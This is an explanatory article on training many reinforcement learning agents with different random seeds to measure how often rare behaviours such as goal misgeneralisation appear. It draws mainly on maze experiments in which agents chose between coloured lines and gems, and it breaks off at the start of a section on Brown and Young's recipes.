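# Many training seeds: measuring how often trained agents develop rare behaviours

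## What a training seed is and what counts as a rare behaviour

Repeated training measures how often a machine-learning procedure produces a system with a particular behaviour. Researchers run the same procedure many times, changing only the random seed, which is the number that starts a program's random number generator. They count how many of the resulting systems show the behaviour. The count is most interesting for situations that training did not cover, because two systems can score equally well on everything in training and still act differently in new situations. Some of these differences appear in only one run out of several hundred.

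Counting on that scale needs a task that takes little compute to train on, such as a small maze game. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 maze agents. They started from an earlier experiment in which an agent competently pursued what may have been the wrong object.

### What happens in a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, picks an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that the designer has attached to some event. In the maze game, the observation is a 64 by 64 pixel picture of the maze, and the useful actions are steps up, down, left and right. The only reward is +10 for reaching the goal object. Each attempt is called an episode, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 steps.

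The agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn the picture into a probability for each move. A training run starts with random weights, so at first the agent wanders. The program records some episodes, adjusts the weights so that moves which led to more reward than expected become more probable, and repeats the process with the adjusted network. In the original maze experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) collected 256 steps at a time from each of many mazes running in parallel, went over that experience three times to update the weights, and continued until the agent had taken 200 million steps. The whole process, from the first random weights to the last update, is one training run and yields one trained agent.

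The maze, which changes between episodes, is a modified version of a game from Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the scenery. Each generated instance is a level, with its own layout, goal position and background. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels. This variety keeps an agent from succeeding with memorised moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper on Procgen, describes agents that trained on levels in a fixed order. They became competent on the first several levels of most games, but testing them with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

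### What the seed controls

A random number generator computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A training run uses that sequence for everything left to chance, including the initial weights, the levels the agent meets, and the move it tries when the network gives several moves a substantial probability. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, sort these influences into nature (the initial weights) and nurture (the stream of experience that follows). The two interact because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. An agent that starts with slightly different weights acts slightly differently, so it learns from different experience.

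Training seeds can be confused with level seeds. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that a seed determines each Procgen level. A level seed determines one maze, while a training seed determines a whole run with thousands of mazes in it. Researchers vary the training seed when they repeat training.

Setting the seed takes more than one line of code because several software libraries have their own random number generators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the same seed in Python, NumPy and PyTorch, and warns that two runs on graphics processors may still not match bit for bit. This is a problem for someone who wants to replay a particular run, but it does little harm to a frequency estimate, which requires independent runs, not exact replays.

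The training recipe is everything about training except the seed: the algorithm, the network, the environment, the settings and the length of training. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to a single laboratory rat, and a recipe (their term is "fully-specified algorithm") to a subspecies. Lab rats are usually docile, but a researcher may still pick up a bad-tempered one, and nobody would describe the subspecies from that animal alone.

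### The yellow line, the red line and the gem

A situation is out of distribution for an agent if training contained nothing of its kind. Agents often fail in such situations by becoming incompetent. Langosco and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a different failure. This line of work began with their experiments in Procgen games, which they present as the first empirical demonstrations of that failure.

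In the maze version, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether it looked for yellow things or for lines. The researchers then put the agent in mazes where the only objects were a yellow gem and a red line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent usually went to the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

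If the designer wanted lines, the agent navigated well but went to the wrong object. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal the designer didn't intend when it is out of distribution. Whether the term applies here depends on the designer's intent, because the reward didn't distinguish between colour and shape. The 89% also needs some caution, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution often erased the line, so in many mazes the agent had no real choice to make.

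Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally. Their definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes through the new environment. The first is that the agent is pursuing a reward. To score this explanation, one computes how probable the path would be for an agent pursuing each candidate reward function, multiplies each probability by the prior plausibility of that reward function, and adds up the results. The second explanation is that the agent is a "device", a rule that maps observations to moves without pursuing a goal. Its score is the corresponding sum over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first score is, on average, larger than the second.

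They tested the definition on a simple grid. One policy headed for the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another had memorised a route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. Its probability was 0.07, so its failure counts as one of capability. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for mazes researchers instead look at which object the agent reaches and how fast.

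*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. One of its examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values it had to ask for. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was before answering. The paper also explains why seeds matter. Two sets of weights can both do well on the training data but differ on new data (a form of underspecification), and which set a run ends up with depends partly on random effects such as the initial weights.

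Later studies use similar environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods in grid worlds and finds some more robust to goal misgeneralization than the usual one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes, and the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. This reverses the yellow-gem result. The mazes, objects and network all differ from the original, so the reversal does not show an effect of the seed, but it does suggest that "agents go by colour" is a poor general rule.

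### Two meanings of "rare"

The 89% figure is a share of test trials. Langosco and colleagues don't count how many other agents trained by the same recipe showed the behaviour, and say only that the behaviour in their experiments was "consistent across multiple random seeds". The share of trials and the share of agents are separate frequencies, and the difference between them becomes large when a behaviour is rare.

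Suppose a laboratory trains 500 agents by one recipe, changing only the seed, and tests each on 500 episodes with a red line and a yellow gem. In one possible outcome, one agent goes for the red line in 495 of its episodes and the other 499 agents never do. In another, every agent goes for the red line exactly once. Agents go for the red line in 495 of the 250,000 total episodes in the first outcome and 500 in the second, which is about 0.2% in both.

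The two outcomes are very different for anyone who uses one of these agents. If the laboratory picks an agent at random and makes a million copies, then under the first outcome there is a 499 in 500 chance that the product never goes for the red line, and a 1 in 500 chance that nearly every copy does so nearly every time. Under the second outcome, the product certainly has the quirk and shows it about once in 500 episodes.

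The across-run frequency is the share of runs that produce an agent with the behaviour, and researchers measure it by repeating the training. The within-agent frequency is the share of episodes in which one trained agent shows the behaviour, and researchers measure it by testing that agent for longer. To count runs, a researcher needs a rule for when an agent "has" a behaviour. If the rule is that the agent goes for the red line in more than half of its episodes, the across-run frequency is 1 in 500 in the first outcome and zero in the second. If one episode is enough, the frequency is still 1 in 500 in the first outcome but 100% in the second.

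Both kinds of rarity occur in practice. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simple game with a cliff to avoid. A small subset learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. Among 512 maze agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found exactly one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rare behaviour within a single agent. A language model may behave well in a small test and still produce something dangerous among billions of queries, so they estimate the probability of a bad output for each query they test and extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more queries. Such a forecast applies only to the model they tested, not to the models that the same recipe would have produced from other seeds.

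*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) had already made this distinction, with separate measures for variability across training runs and variability across repeated trials of one fixed agent. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained agents from 10 seeds on each of five Atari video games and had every agent play 100 games. With one algorithm on Q\*bert, individual agents' scores fell into two clusters, and the average score was among the least common. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared when the researchers pooled all the agents' scores. A chart of pooled scores can look much the same in both cases, so researchers can tell where the variation comes from only if they keep each agent's scores separate.

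### From one agent to a recipe

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a training recipe, for instance that it produces agents that rely on colour, or that a new reward makes a model more honest, but they often have only one agent as evidence. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language-model agents, every result in the main text comes from a single run with seed 0, though an appendix adds experiments with two seeds. Brown and Young had 298 agents, but these came from many different training sequences with one seed each. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the large number of related sequences serves a similar purpose to extra seeds. That seems reasonable for a broad trend, such as shape mattering more than colour. It helps less with a single odd agent, whose behaviour could come from its training sequence or just its seed.

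Even a few extra runs can change a conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports results from three seeds for each of two reward objectives. For one objective, the measured effects on the model's behaviour were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who had trained only with the second seed would have reported a negative effect, although the other two runs showed a positive one. The differences between runs were also larger than the difference between the two objectives.

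Those three numbers measure an effect that any run can show to some degree. A behaviour that appears in one run in 500 would most likely be missing from all three. What we can conclude about a training recipe therefore depends on whether we train one agent, five or five hundred. A single agent that shows a behaviour proves that the recipe can produce it, but doesn't tell us whether the next seed would produce it again.

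## How simplified environments and parallel hardware cut the cost of a run

Five hundred runs of the original maze experiment would be beyond the budget of most university groups. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that one run takes about 40 GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.) At that rate, 500 runs would occupy a single GPU for more than two years.

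Researchers have shortened training runs in two ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze so that an agent could learn it from less experience. Other groups rewrote simple games to run on the same chip as the neural network, which speeds up each run and lets them train thousands of agents at once. Both approaches can change the task, so a behaviour that is common in the faster version may be rare or absent in the original.

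### Four changes to the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the maze mainly to fix a measurement problem, and they describe the speed as a "welcome side effect". The game draws each maze as a picture 512 pixels wide, then shrinks it to 64 pixels for the agent. The original mazes ranged from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and in the largest, a square ends up only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels each.

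The missing line could have affected training as well as the test. If the goal is often invisible in training, heading for yellow pixels isn't enough to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may also have learned a search rule such as "follow the left wall".

They first changed the colours of the objects. The original yellow gem and yellow line were slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. The new gems and lines come in eight pure colours, in which the red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 255, the maximum, so a yellow gem now matches a yellow line exactly. This made the measurement cleaner, but there is no obvious reason it would speed up training.

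Ramanauskas and Şimşek also fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed the padding around it. Each square is now about 13 pixels across, so both objects are visible in every level. The smaller maze probably also accounts for most of the speedup, although they don't report how much each change saved. An agent learns little from an episode in which it never finds the reward. In the small maze, even an agent that moves at random reaches a goal in 96 steps on average, well within the 500-step limit, so agents get useful experience from the start of training.

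The third change removed dead ends. In the original mazes, one object could sit in the only corridor leading to the other, and Langosco and colleagues had to exclude such cases from their 89% figure. Without dead ends, there is always another route, but the agent can still touch an object by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference.

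Finally, reaching either object now ends a test episode, and each object gives a different reward. The reward shows which object the agent reached first, so a program can score millions of episodes without anyone watching them. This change affects only testing, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed for training.

### What 341 GPU-hours buys

A run in the simplified maze takes about 40 GPU-minutes, one sixtieth of the original GPU time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this mainly to agents needing fewer steps. They trained their first 100 agents for 10 million steps each, while Langosco and colleagues used 200 million, which accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of three must come from steps that take less GPU time or from other savings, which they don't itemise.

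Their largest experiment had 512 runs. At 40 minutes each, these took about 341 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,500 for the same number of runs in the original maze. A laboratory with ten GPUs could finish the faster version in a day and a half, but the original would take twelve weeks. In the original maze, 341 GPU-hours would be enough for only eight runs.

Testing adds little computation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each of the 512 agents on 11 pairs of objects with 1,000 levels per pair, or about 5.6 million episodes in total. A trained agent needs about four steps to reach a goal, so the whole test would take about 22 million steps if every agent were that quick, roughly as many as two training runs. The real number is higher because some agents get lost when the objects are unfamiliar.

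### Training many agents in one program

Reinforcement learning usually runs the game on the CPU and the agent's neural network on a GPU. At every step, the computer copies an observation to the GPU, waits for the network to choose a move, and copies the move back. A small network chooses a move very quickly, so the GPU sits idle for much of the run.

Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues (2021), in *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a design called Anakin that removes the copying. They developed it at DeepMind for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, but it also works on GPUs.

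The programmer starts by writing the game as a pure function, whose output depends only on its input. It takes the current state of the game and a move, and returns the next state and the reward. Because the function stores nothing between calls, the programmer has to pass in everything it needs, including the random numbers. The network and the rule for updating its weights are also written as pure functions. JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, can then compile the whole training loop into one program. The program repeatedly runs some steps of the game, calculates how the weights should change and updates them, all on the accelerator (the GPU or TPU), while the CPU does little more than start the program.

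The next step uses a JAX operation called vmap, which turns a function that handles one maze into a function that handles a stack of mazes. The chip then applies each operation to the whole stack at once. Hessel and colleagues use these stacks to give one agent more experience. They average the weight updates from all the games, so every copy of the agent keeps the same weights.

To train many different agents, a researcher applies vmap to the whole training run and leaves out any averaging between runs. Suppose that the function train(k) performs one run from the seed k and returns the trained weights w. Then vmap turns it into a function that takes N seeds and returns N sets of weights:

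(k₁, k₂, …, k_N) → (w₁, w₂, …, w_N)

*NAVIX* (Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues, 2024) gives a short code pattern for running many seeds in parallel, which splits one master seed into 1,000 seeds and passes them all to a vectorised function. The agents in the example only play random moves, but the same pattern works for training. Each agent then has its own initial weights and its own stream of experience, so each counts as a separate training run even though they all share a chip.

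Hessel and colleagues also describe Anakin experiments as deterministic. Determinism helps a researcher who finds one strange agent among a thousand and wants to retrain it to see when the behaviour appeared.

### Measured gains

NAVIX is a rewrite in JAX of MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. Pignatelli and colleagues trained 2,048 agents at once to cross an empty room. Each agent trained for a million steps with PPO, the same algorithm as the maze agents. All 2,048 finished in under 50 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A single agent in the original MiniGrid took around 240 seconds.

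The NAVIX paper reports a speed-up of over 200,000 times, but this seems too high as a measure of computing time saved per agent. Each agent plays in 16 copies of the room, and the calculation multiplies NAVIX's speed by 16 without doing the same for MiniGrid. Dividing the stated times gives a speed-up of roughly 10,000 times per agent, which is still enough to cut the computing time for 500 runs from a day and a half to less than a minute.

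The gain is similar in JaxMARL, a library for training several agents that act in the same game. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports a speed-up of 12,500 times when many seeds train together on one very simple game, in which a few particles on a plane spread out over a set of landmarks. A single run is about 14 times faster than in existing libraries, so most of the gain comes from training many seeds at once.

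Another of their measurements shows that a single run leaves much of the chip idle. They completed 1,024 runs of the same game in 198 seconds with a different algorithm, QMIX. They report 130 seconds for a single run with an algorithm of the same family, so about a thousand extra runs increased the time by only about half.

The GPU's speed advantage depends on running many games at once, and a single game can be slower on a GPU than on a CPU. A single copy of the original particle game runs at about 83,000 steps per second, compared with 5,500 for the JAX version. With 10,000 copies, the JAX version reaches 40 million steps per second.

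Bonnet, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *JUMANJI*, tested why training runs faster as a single program. Jumanji is a suite of 22 puzzles, packing problems and routing problems written in JAX. In a task where the agent connects pairs of points on a grid, they moved the parts of the training loop from the CPU to the GPU one at a time, starting with the weight updates, then the choice of moves, and finally the game itself. Moving the game gave most of the speed-up, because data no longer had to be copied between the CPU and the GPU.

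More recent work applies these methods to more realistic tasks, with smaller gains. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) simulate a robot arm that helps a person with tasks such as eating and washing. On the task with the largest speedup, the simulation alone runs 412 times faster than a single copy of Assistive Gym, an older CPU simulator. A whole training run of 40 million steps is about 25 times faster, taking 20 minutes instead of 8.3 hours, though they call this comparison "indicative rather than controlled". The 25-fold figure is more useful for estimating compute time because it includes the learning. It doesn't include any further speedup from training several seeds at once, which the software also supports.

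500 runs at twenty minutes each would still take about 167 GPU-hours, half as many as the 512 maze agents took. Hinckeldey and colleagues used the speed to train 630 simulated people for each task, with different preferences and disabilities, so they varied the recipe as well as the seed.

### Where the gain ends

The GPU has to hold the weights and recent experience of every agent at once. With 2,048 agents on an 80-gigabyte GPU, each gets about 40 megabytes. This is plenty for a small network in a grid world, but algorithms that learn from a large store of past experience need more. Rutherford and colleagues left the card game Hanabi and some of their larger battle scenarios out of one comparison because these stores took up too much GPU memory.

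Larger networks also use up the idle capacity that lets extra runs train in almost no extra time. Once one network keeps the whole chip busy, training two together takes about twice as long as training one. Batching over seeds therefore doesn't make it cheap to retrain a large language model.

Even some small games suit a GPU badly, because it gets its speed from performing the same operation on the whole stack, and different games in the stack may need different operations. A Rubik's cube has 18 possible turns, and Bonnet and colleagues explain that the vectorised version computes all 18 for every cube and then keeps the one the agent chose. Starting new episodes can also waste computing. Scrambling a fresh cube takes about 100 times as much computing as a turn, and a simple implementation scrambles every cube at every step in case an episode has ended. Bonnet and colleagues provide an alternative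 that resets only the finished games, one after another.

Other environments can't run on the accelerator, because nobody has written them as pure functions or because they depend on a commercial game engine. Hessel and colleagues offer a second design, Sebulba, for these environments. The games stay on the CPU, while some of the accelerator's cores choose moves and the others update the weights. With this design they trained an agent on 200 million frames of an Atari game in about an hour, for about $2.88 in 2021. At that price, 500 runs would cost about $1,440. Many runs can therefore be affordable without rewriting the environment, at least for simple video games, although 500 runs would take about 500 machine-hours instead of a minute.

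A rewritten environment may also differ from the original. Rutherford and colleagues replaced StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with a simplified version called SMAX, in which units are discs on a plane and lack some of their special abilities. Some scenarios became much harder and others much easier. NAVIX gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, whereas MiniGrid gives less the longer the agent takes. Assistax has no soft materials such as cloth, and it ignores collisions between parts that are unlikely to touch. These changes may be harmless when comparing algorithms, but they matter more when measuring a rare behaviour, because changing the environment can change how often the behaviour develops.

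### What a simpler environment can change

Simplifying the maze also leaves fewer possible explanations for an agent's behaviour. In the original maze, an agent could go to the gem because of its colour, because the line was invisible, or because the line was behind the gem. The simplified maze rules out the last two explanations. Researchers can then test an explanation by changing one colour or one background and training 100 new agents, which takes about 67 GPU-hours. They couldn't do this with eight agents that each took a lot of compute to train.

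The main objection to using a simple environment is that it may remove the behaviour researchers want to study. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede that their maze may not be diverse enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation. They would expect more complex agents that learn from images to have a preference between colour and shape, even if the maze agents did not. The concern is reasonable, because an agent that only has to find one bright object on a 5 by 5 grid has little need to represent shape. If few maze agents follow shape, the maze could be the reason, and the result may tell us little about agents trained on richer images.

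An experiment by Bonnet and colleagues supports the worry about variety. They trained two agents to find short routes through a set of cities, one only on maps with cities scattered at random and the other on a mixture of four kinds of map. The two agents showed no significant difference on randomly scattered maps, but the agent with more varied training found shorter routes on 1,020 unfamiliar maps made from real chip layouts. A researcher who tested the agents only on familiar kinds of map would have missed this effect.

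Simplification can also preserve a behaviour while changing its cause. The first agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in their new maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original agent did. They trace the preference in the simplified maze largely to the colour channel (red, green or blue) through which an agent learns to detect its goal. The same explanation may hold in the original maze, but there the line was often invisible and the agent may have been following a wall. Counting how often agents choose each object can't distinguish between these causes.

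A behaviour's frequency is probably the finding least likely to carry over from a simplified environment to the original. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first kept the original game's textured backgrounds. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. When they trained and tested new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Changing the background altered the share of agents with each preference, even though the background has nothing to do with the goal. A frequency of 1 in 512 from the black-background maze is therefore not an estimate for the original maze, let alone for a different kind of agent.

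### Checking a simplified environment

The most basic check is to reproduce the original result before running anything else, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. If their first agent had gone to the red line, they would have had reason to suspect that the new maze had removed the behaviour. But one agent can't show that the behaviour is equally common in both mazes, so a stronger check would compare several agents from each. Eight runs of the original would take 320 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the 512 simplified runs. They would reveal a large difference in how often a common behaviour occurs, but almost nothing about a behaviour that appears once in 500 runs. Checking that directly would take the thousands of GPU-hours that the simplification was meant to save.

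Researchers can partly test how simplifications affect a behaviour's frequency by restoring one feature at a time and training a new batch of agents after each change. In the 5 by 5 maze, for example, they could restore dead ends or the original object colours. The background experiments did the reverse, removing a feature and comparing the results. Restoring the maze's full size will probably take the most compute, so it makes sense to increase the size gradually and see whether the frequency levels off or keeps changing. If it keeps changing, there is no good basis for extrapolating to the full-sized maze. Restoring features one at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two features are combined, such as a thin line vanishing when the picture of a large maze is shrunk.

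The agents have to remain competent at each stage, because researchers can't tell which object an agent prefers if it can't reach either one. Competence can fall quickly as a task gets harder. Bonnet and colleagues trained agents on Rubik's cubes scrambled with different numbers of turns. The agent solved 98.7% of cubes scrambled with three turns, but only 21.3% of those scrambled with seven.

When a game has been rewritten to run on an accelerator, researchers can compare the two versions directly. Rutherford and colleagues recorded 10,000 sequences of moves in the original Hanabi program and replayed them in their own, which produced the same states and scores. For the cooking game Overcooked, they trained agents in the new version and tested them in both, with similar results. These checks take little computation because they don't require repeating hundreds of training runs. They can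 establish that a rewrite is faithful to the original, but they don't help with a maze that was deliberately made different.

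## What over 1,000 maze agents showed

In the simplified maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 1,012 agents, 512 by one recipe and 100 by each of five others. The recipes differed in the colour of the line the agent had to reach and in the background of the maze. Agents trained by the same recipe differed only in their seed.

### Two numbers for each agent

Each test puts an agent in mazes with two objects and measures its preference and capability. Preference is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a particular object before the other. Capability is measured by mean episode length, which runs from about 4 steps for a trained agent to 96 for a random one.

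The preference is hard to interpret without the episode length. An agent that wanders at random may reach each object first about half the time, and so will a competent agent that treats the two objects alike. The researchers are most concerned when one training recipe produces two agents that both reach an object in about four steps but go to different objects.

Every agent in a group faced the same 1,000 levels, none of which it had seen in training. This meant no agent could score a higher preference for the gem than another just because the gem was closer in its mazes.

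Agents sometimes touch the other object by accident, so 80% counts as a full preference for one object and 20% as a full preference for the other. A figure well above 80% suggests that the agent steers around the other object. The 80% is a rough guide, since it comes from testing one agent with one pair of objects.

Mean episode length can also make an agent look worse than random even though it is fully competent in most mazes. For example, if an agent solves four out of every five levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the fifth until the episode ends at 500 steps, its mean is about 103, slightly worse than a random agent's. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge the problem and say that such agents were rare.

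### The first 100 agents

The researchers trained the first group of 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with the original game's textured backgrounds. They then tested all 100 with a red line and a yellow gem, as Langosco and colleagues had done. Most agents still navigated the mazes well and strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but reached one of the objects as quickly as the other agents did.

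If the agents were simply following the colour yellow, a green line should attract them no more than a red one. When the researchers tested the same 100 agents with a green line instead of a red one, most stayed capable, but many now preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their training seed, so the seed determined whether an agent would have satisfied a designer who wanted it to seek lines.

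A preference for shape doesn't explain the results either, because an agent that sought lines of any colour would also have chosen the red line. In a third test, with a blue line, some agents lost capability, which led the researchers to look at how the agents receive colour.

### The colour-channel hypothesis

An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. A pure yellow pixel is 255 in the red channel, 255 in the green and 0 in the blue. People see yellow as a single colour and can't separate the red from the green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare the agent's situation to hearing the note D as the notes C and E played together.

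Agents could therefore earn the same reward by finding the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel, or both, which the designer probably hadn't noticed. On a textured background, they could also use the blue channel, where the line shows up as a gap in the texture. The researchers hypothesize that the seed determines which channel an agent comes to rely on, and that the channel largely determines what the agent does when it meets new objects.

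The hypothesis is easiest to follow on a plain black background, where an object is invisible in any channel where its value is 0.

| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

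Agents that rely on the red channel can't detect a green line, so they go to the yellow gem. Agents that rely on the green channel can detect both, and the researchers think these are the ones that preferred the green line. If so, an arbitrary choice of channel would explain why some agents seem to prefer shape and others colour.

Shape still seems to have some influence. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only this channel and ignored shape should favour neither. If agents that use only this channel do favour the line, they have probably learned something about its outline.

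The hypothesis alone doesn't explain why so few agents went to the red line in the first test. A yellow goal looks the same in the red and green channels, so about as many agents should rely on red as on green. The researchers suspected that the backgrounds were the cause. They measured the colours in the game's textures and found that some were more common than others, which could make an object easier to detect in one channel than in another.

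### Black backgrounds

To test this, they trained 100 new agents on the yellow line against plain black and tested each with 14 pairs of objects, on 1,000 levels per pair. The results for the red and green lines were much closer than before, which supports the suspicion.

Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned through both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some capability in this test, unlike those that preferred the green line. The researchers suggest that the colour of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent could be responsible.

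The two tests can also be compared agent by agent. An agent that relies on green can't detect the red line, so it should choose the green line over the red line in the first test and the yellow gem over the red line in the second. An agent that relies on red should choose the red line in the first test and can detect both objects in the second. Across the 100 agents, a stronger preference for green over red should therefore go with a stronger preference for the gem over the red line.

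Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to these two preferences and obtained an R² of 0.56, meaning that an agent's preference between green and red accounts for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. They call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

Chance in the test episodes can't explain much of the remaining variation in the agents' preferences. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of a preference (the typical size of its random error) is at most 1.6 percentage points, while the preferences range over most of the scale. Some of the remaining variation may come from agents that use red, because they can detect both the gem and the red line, and the hypothesis doesn't determine which they should choose.

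Agent-8894, named after its training seed like the other agents, departs far from the pattern. It prefers the green line to the red line, which suggests that it relies on the green channel, but it also prefers the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on green couldn't detect the red line. The researchers suggest that it learned both colour and shape, with a weaker preference for green than for lines. The main text places it at the bottom right of the plot, which fits the preferences they describe, but an appendix places it at the top left.

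The evidence for the hypothesis is all behavioural. A more direct test would be to blank out one channel of the picture and check whether the agent can still find the yellow line.

Another test used a black line and a black gem, which are invisible on a black background. Some agents still reached an object in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know how. An agent that searches the maze without retracing its steps would beat a random one, so these agents may have learned how to explore as well as how to detect the goal.

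They also trained two groups on grey backgrounds, 100 agents on a yellow line and 100 on a red one. A line of any colour stands out from grey in all three channels. As they expected, the difference between red and green lines disappeared again, but many more agents lost capability.

### A split with only one channel

The result that fits the hypothesis least well comes from 100 agents trained on a red line against black. A pure red line is visible in only one channel, so the agents couldn't choose between channels, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this and leave it for future work.

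An agent that relies on the red channel could still choose either object, because the yellow line and the red gem are equally bright in it. Only the line has the right shape, and only the gem is dark in the green channel, as the goal was in training. An agent that also went by the outline would choose the line, while one that treated green as a sign of something other than the goal would choose the gem. Training didn't reward either strategy over the other, so different seeds could plausibly lead to different choices. This explanation fits the split, but nobody has tested it.

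There is some evidence that green affected these agents' behaviour. When they had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, they reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes, which is more often than if they had ignored the other line. The researchers suggest that the agents may have perceived green and blue lines as walls.

Agent-1983, from the same group, did nearly the opposite. It slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and given a choice between a blue line and a green line, it competently went for the blue one. The agent had only ever been rewarded for reaching a red line, and red and blue share no colour channel.

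### The 512 white-line agents

After noticing stray points in many of their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a larger experiment to look for outliers. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is 255 in every colour channel, so an agent could learn the task through red, green, blue or any combination. This leaves more room for agents to differ.

The researchers tested the agents in 11 settings. Three of these set a white gem against a red, yellow or white line, and the others used two lines. Each setting gave a preference and a mean episode length, so each agent had 22 numbers. They searched the resulting table with clustering and outlier-detection software, and by sorting the columns and looking at the extremes. Many of the oddities they found belong to a single agent out of the 512.

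Agent-439 is the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. The yellow line has the trained shape but matches white in only two of the three colour channels, while the gem has the wrong shape but matches in all three. An agent that relied entirely on the blue channel would behave this way, because a yellow line is invisible in that channel. But reliance on blue can't fully explain the preference, because Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both had a very high preference for blue lines and neither matched Agent-439 in this test.

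**Agent-2875** performed worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. It also strongly preferred purple lines, which are visible in the red and blue channels. It may need a signal in more than one channel before it treats something as a goal. Failing to recognise the lines would not fully explain the worse-than-random performance, because an agent has to get stuck or avoid the objects to do worse than random movement.

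Agent-56 and Agent-3824 were trained on a white line but did not prefer it to a yellow one. They seem to ignore the blue channel, the only one in which the two lines differ.

Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two white lines. It had learned to reach an identical line, but with only one in the maze. The researchers don't explain the failure. The two lines could plausibly have pulled the agent in opposite directions, making it step back and forth between them.

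**Agent-2505** had no colour preference and was highly capable in every setting. It is on the list because it is unusual, but an outlier can behave better than a typical agent. If the designer wanted an agent that reaches lines whatever their colour, this one comes closer than the others on the list.

The list also includes at least one probable false alarm. Agent-6406 preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the margins were so small that the researchers call this circular preference almost surely a statistical artefact. Searching 22 numbers for each of 512 agents will turn up some odd patterns by chance, so the list is best read as a set of candidates. Finding one agent like Agent-439 in 512 runs also gives only a rough idea of how often the recipe produces such agents.

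### Brown and Young's many recipes

In a May 2026 paper, Brown and Young asked how an agent's training history affects what it pursues later. Answering this required varying the training recipe, and they ran each version once.

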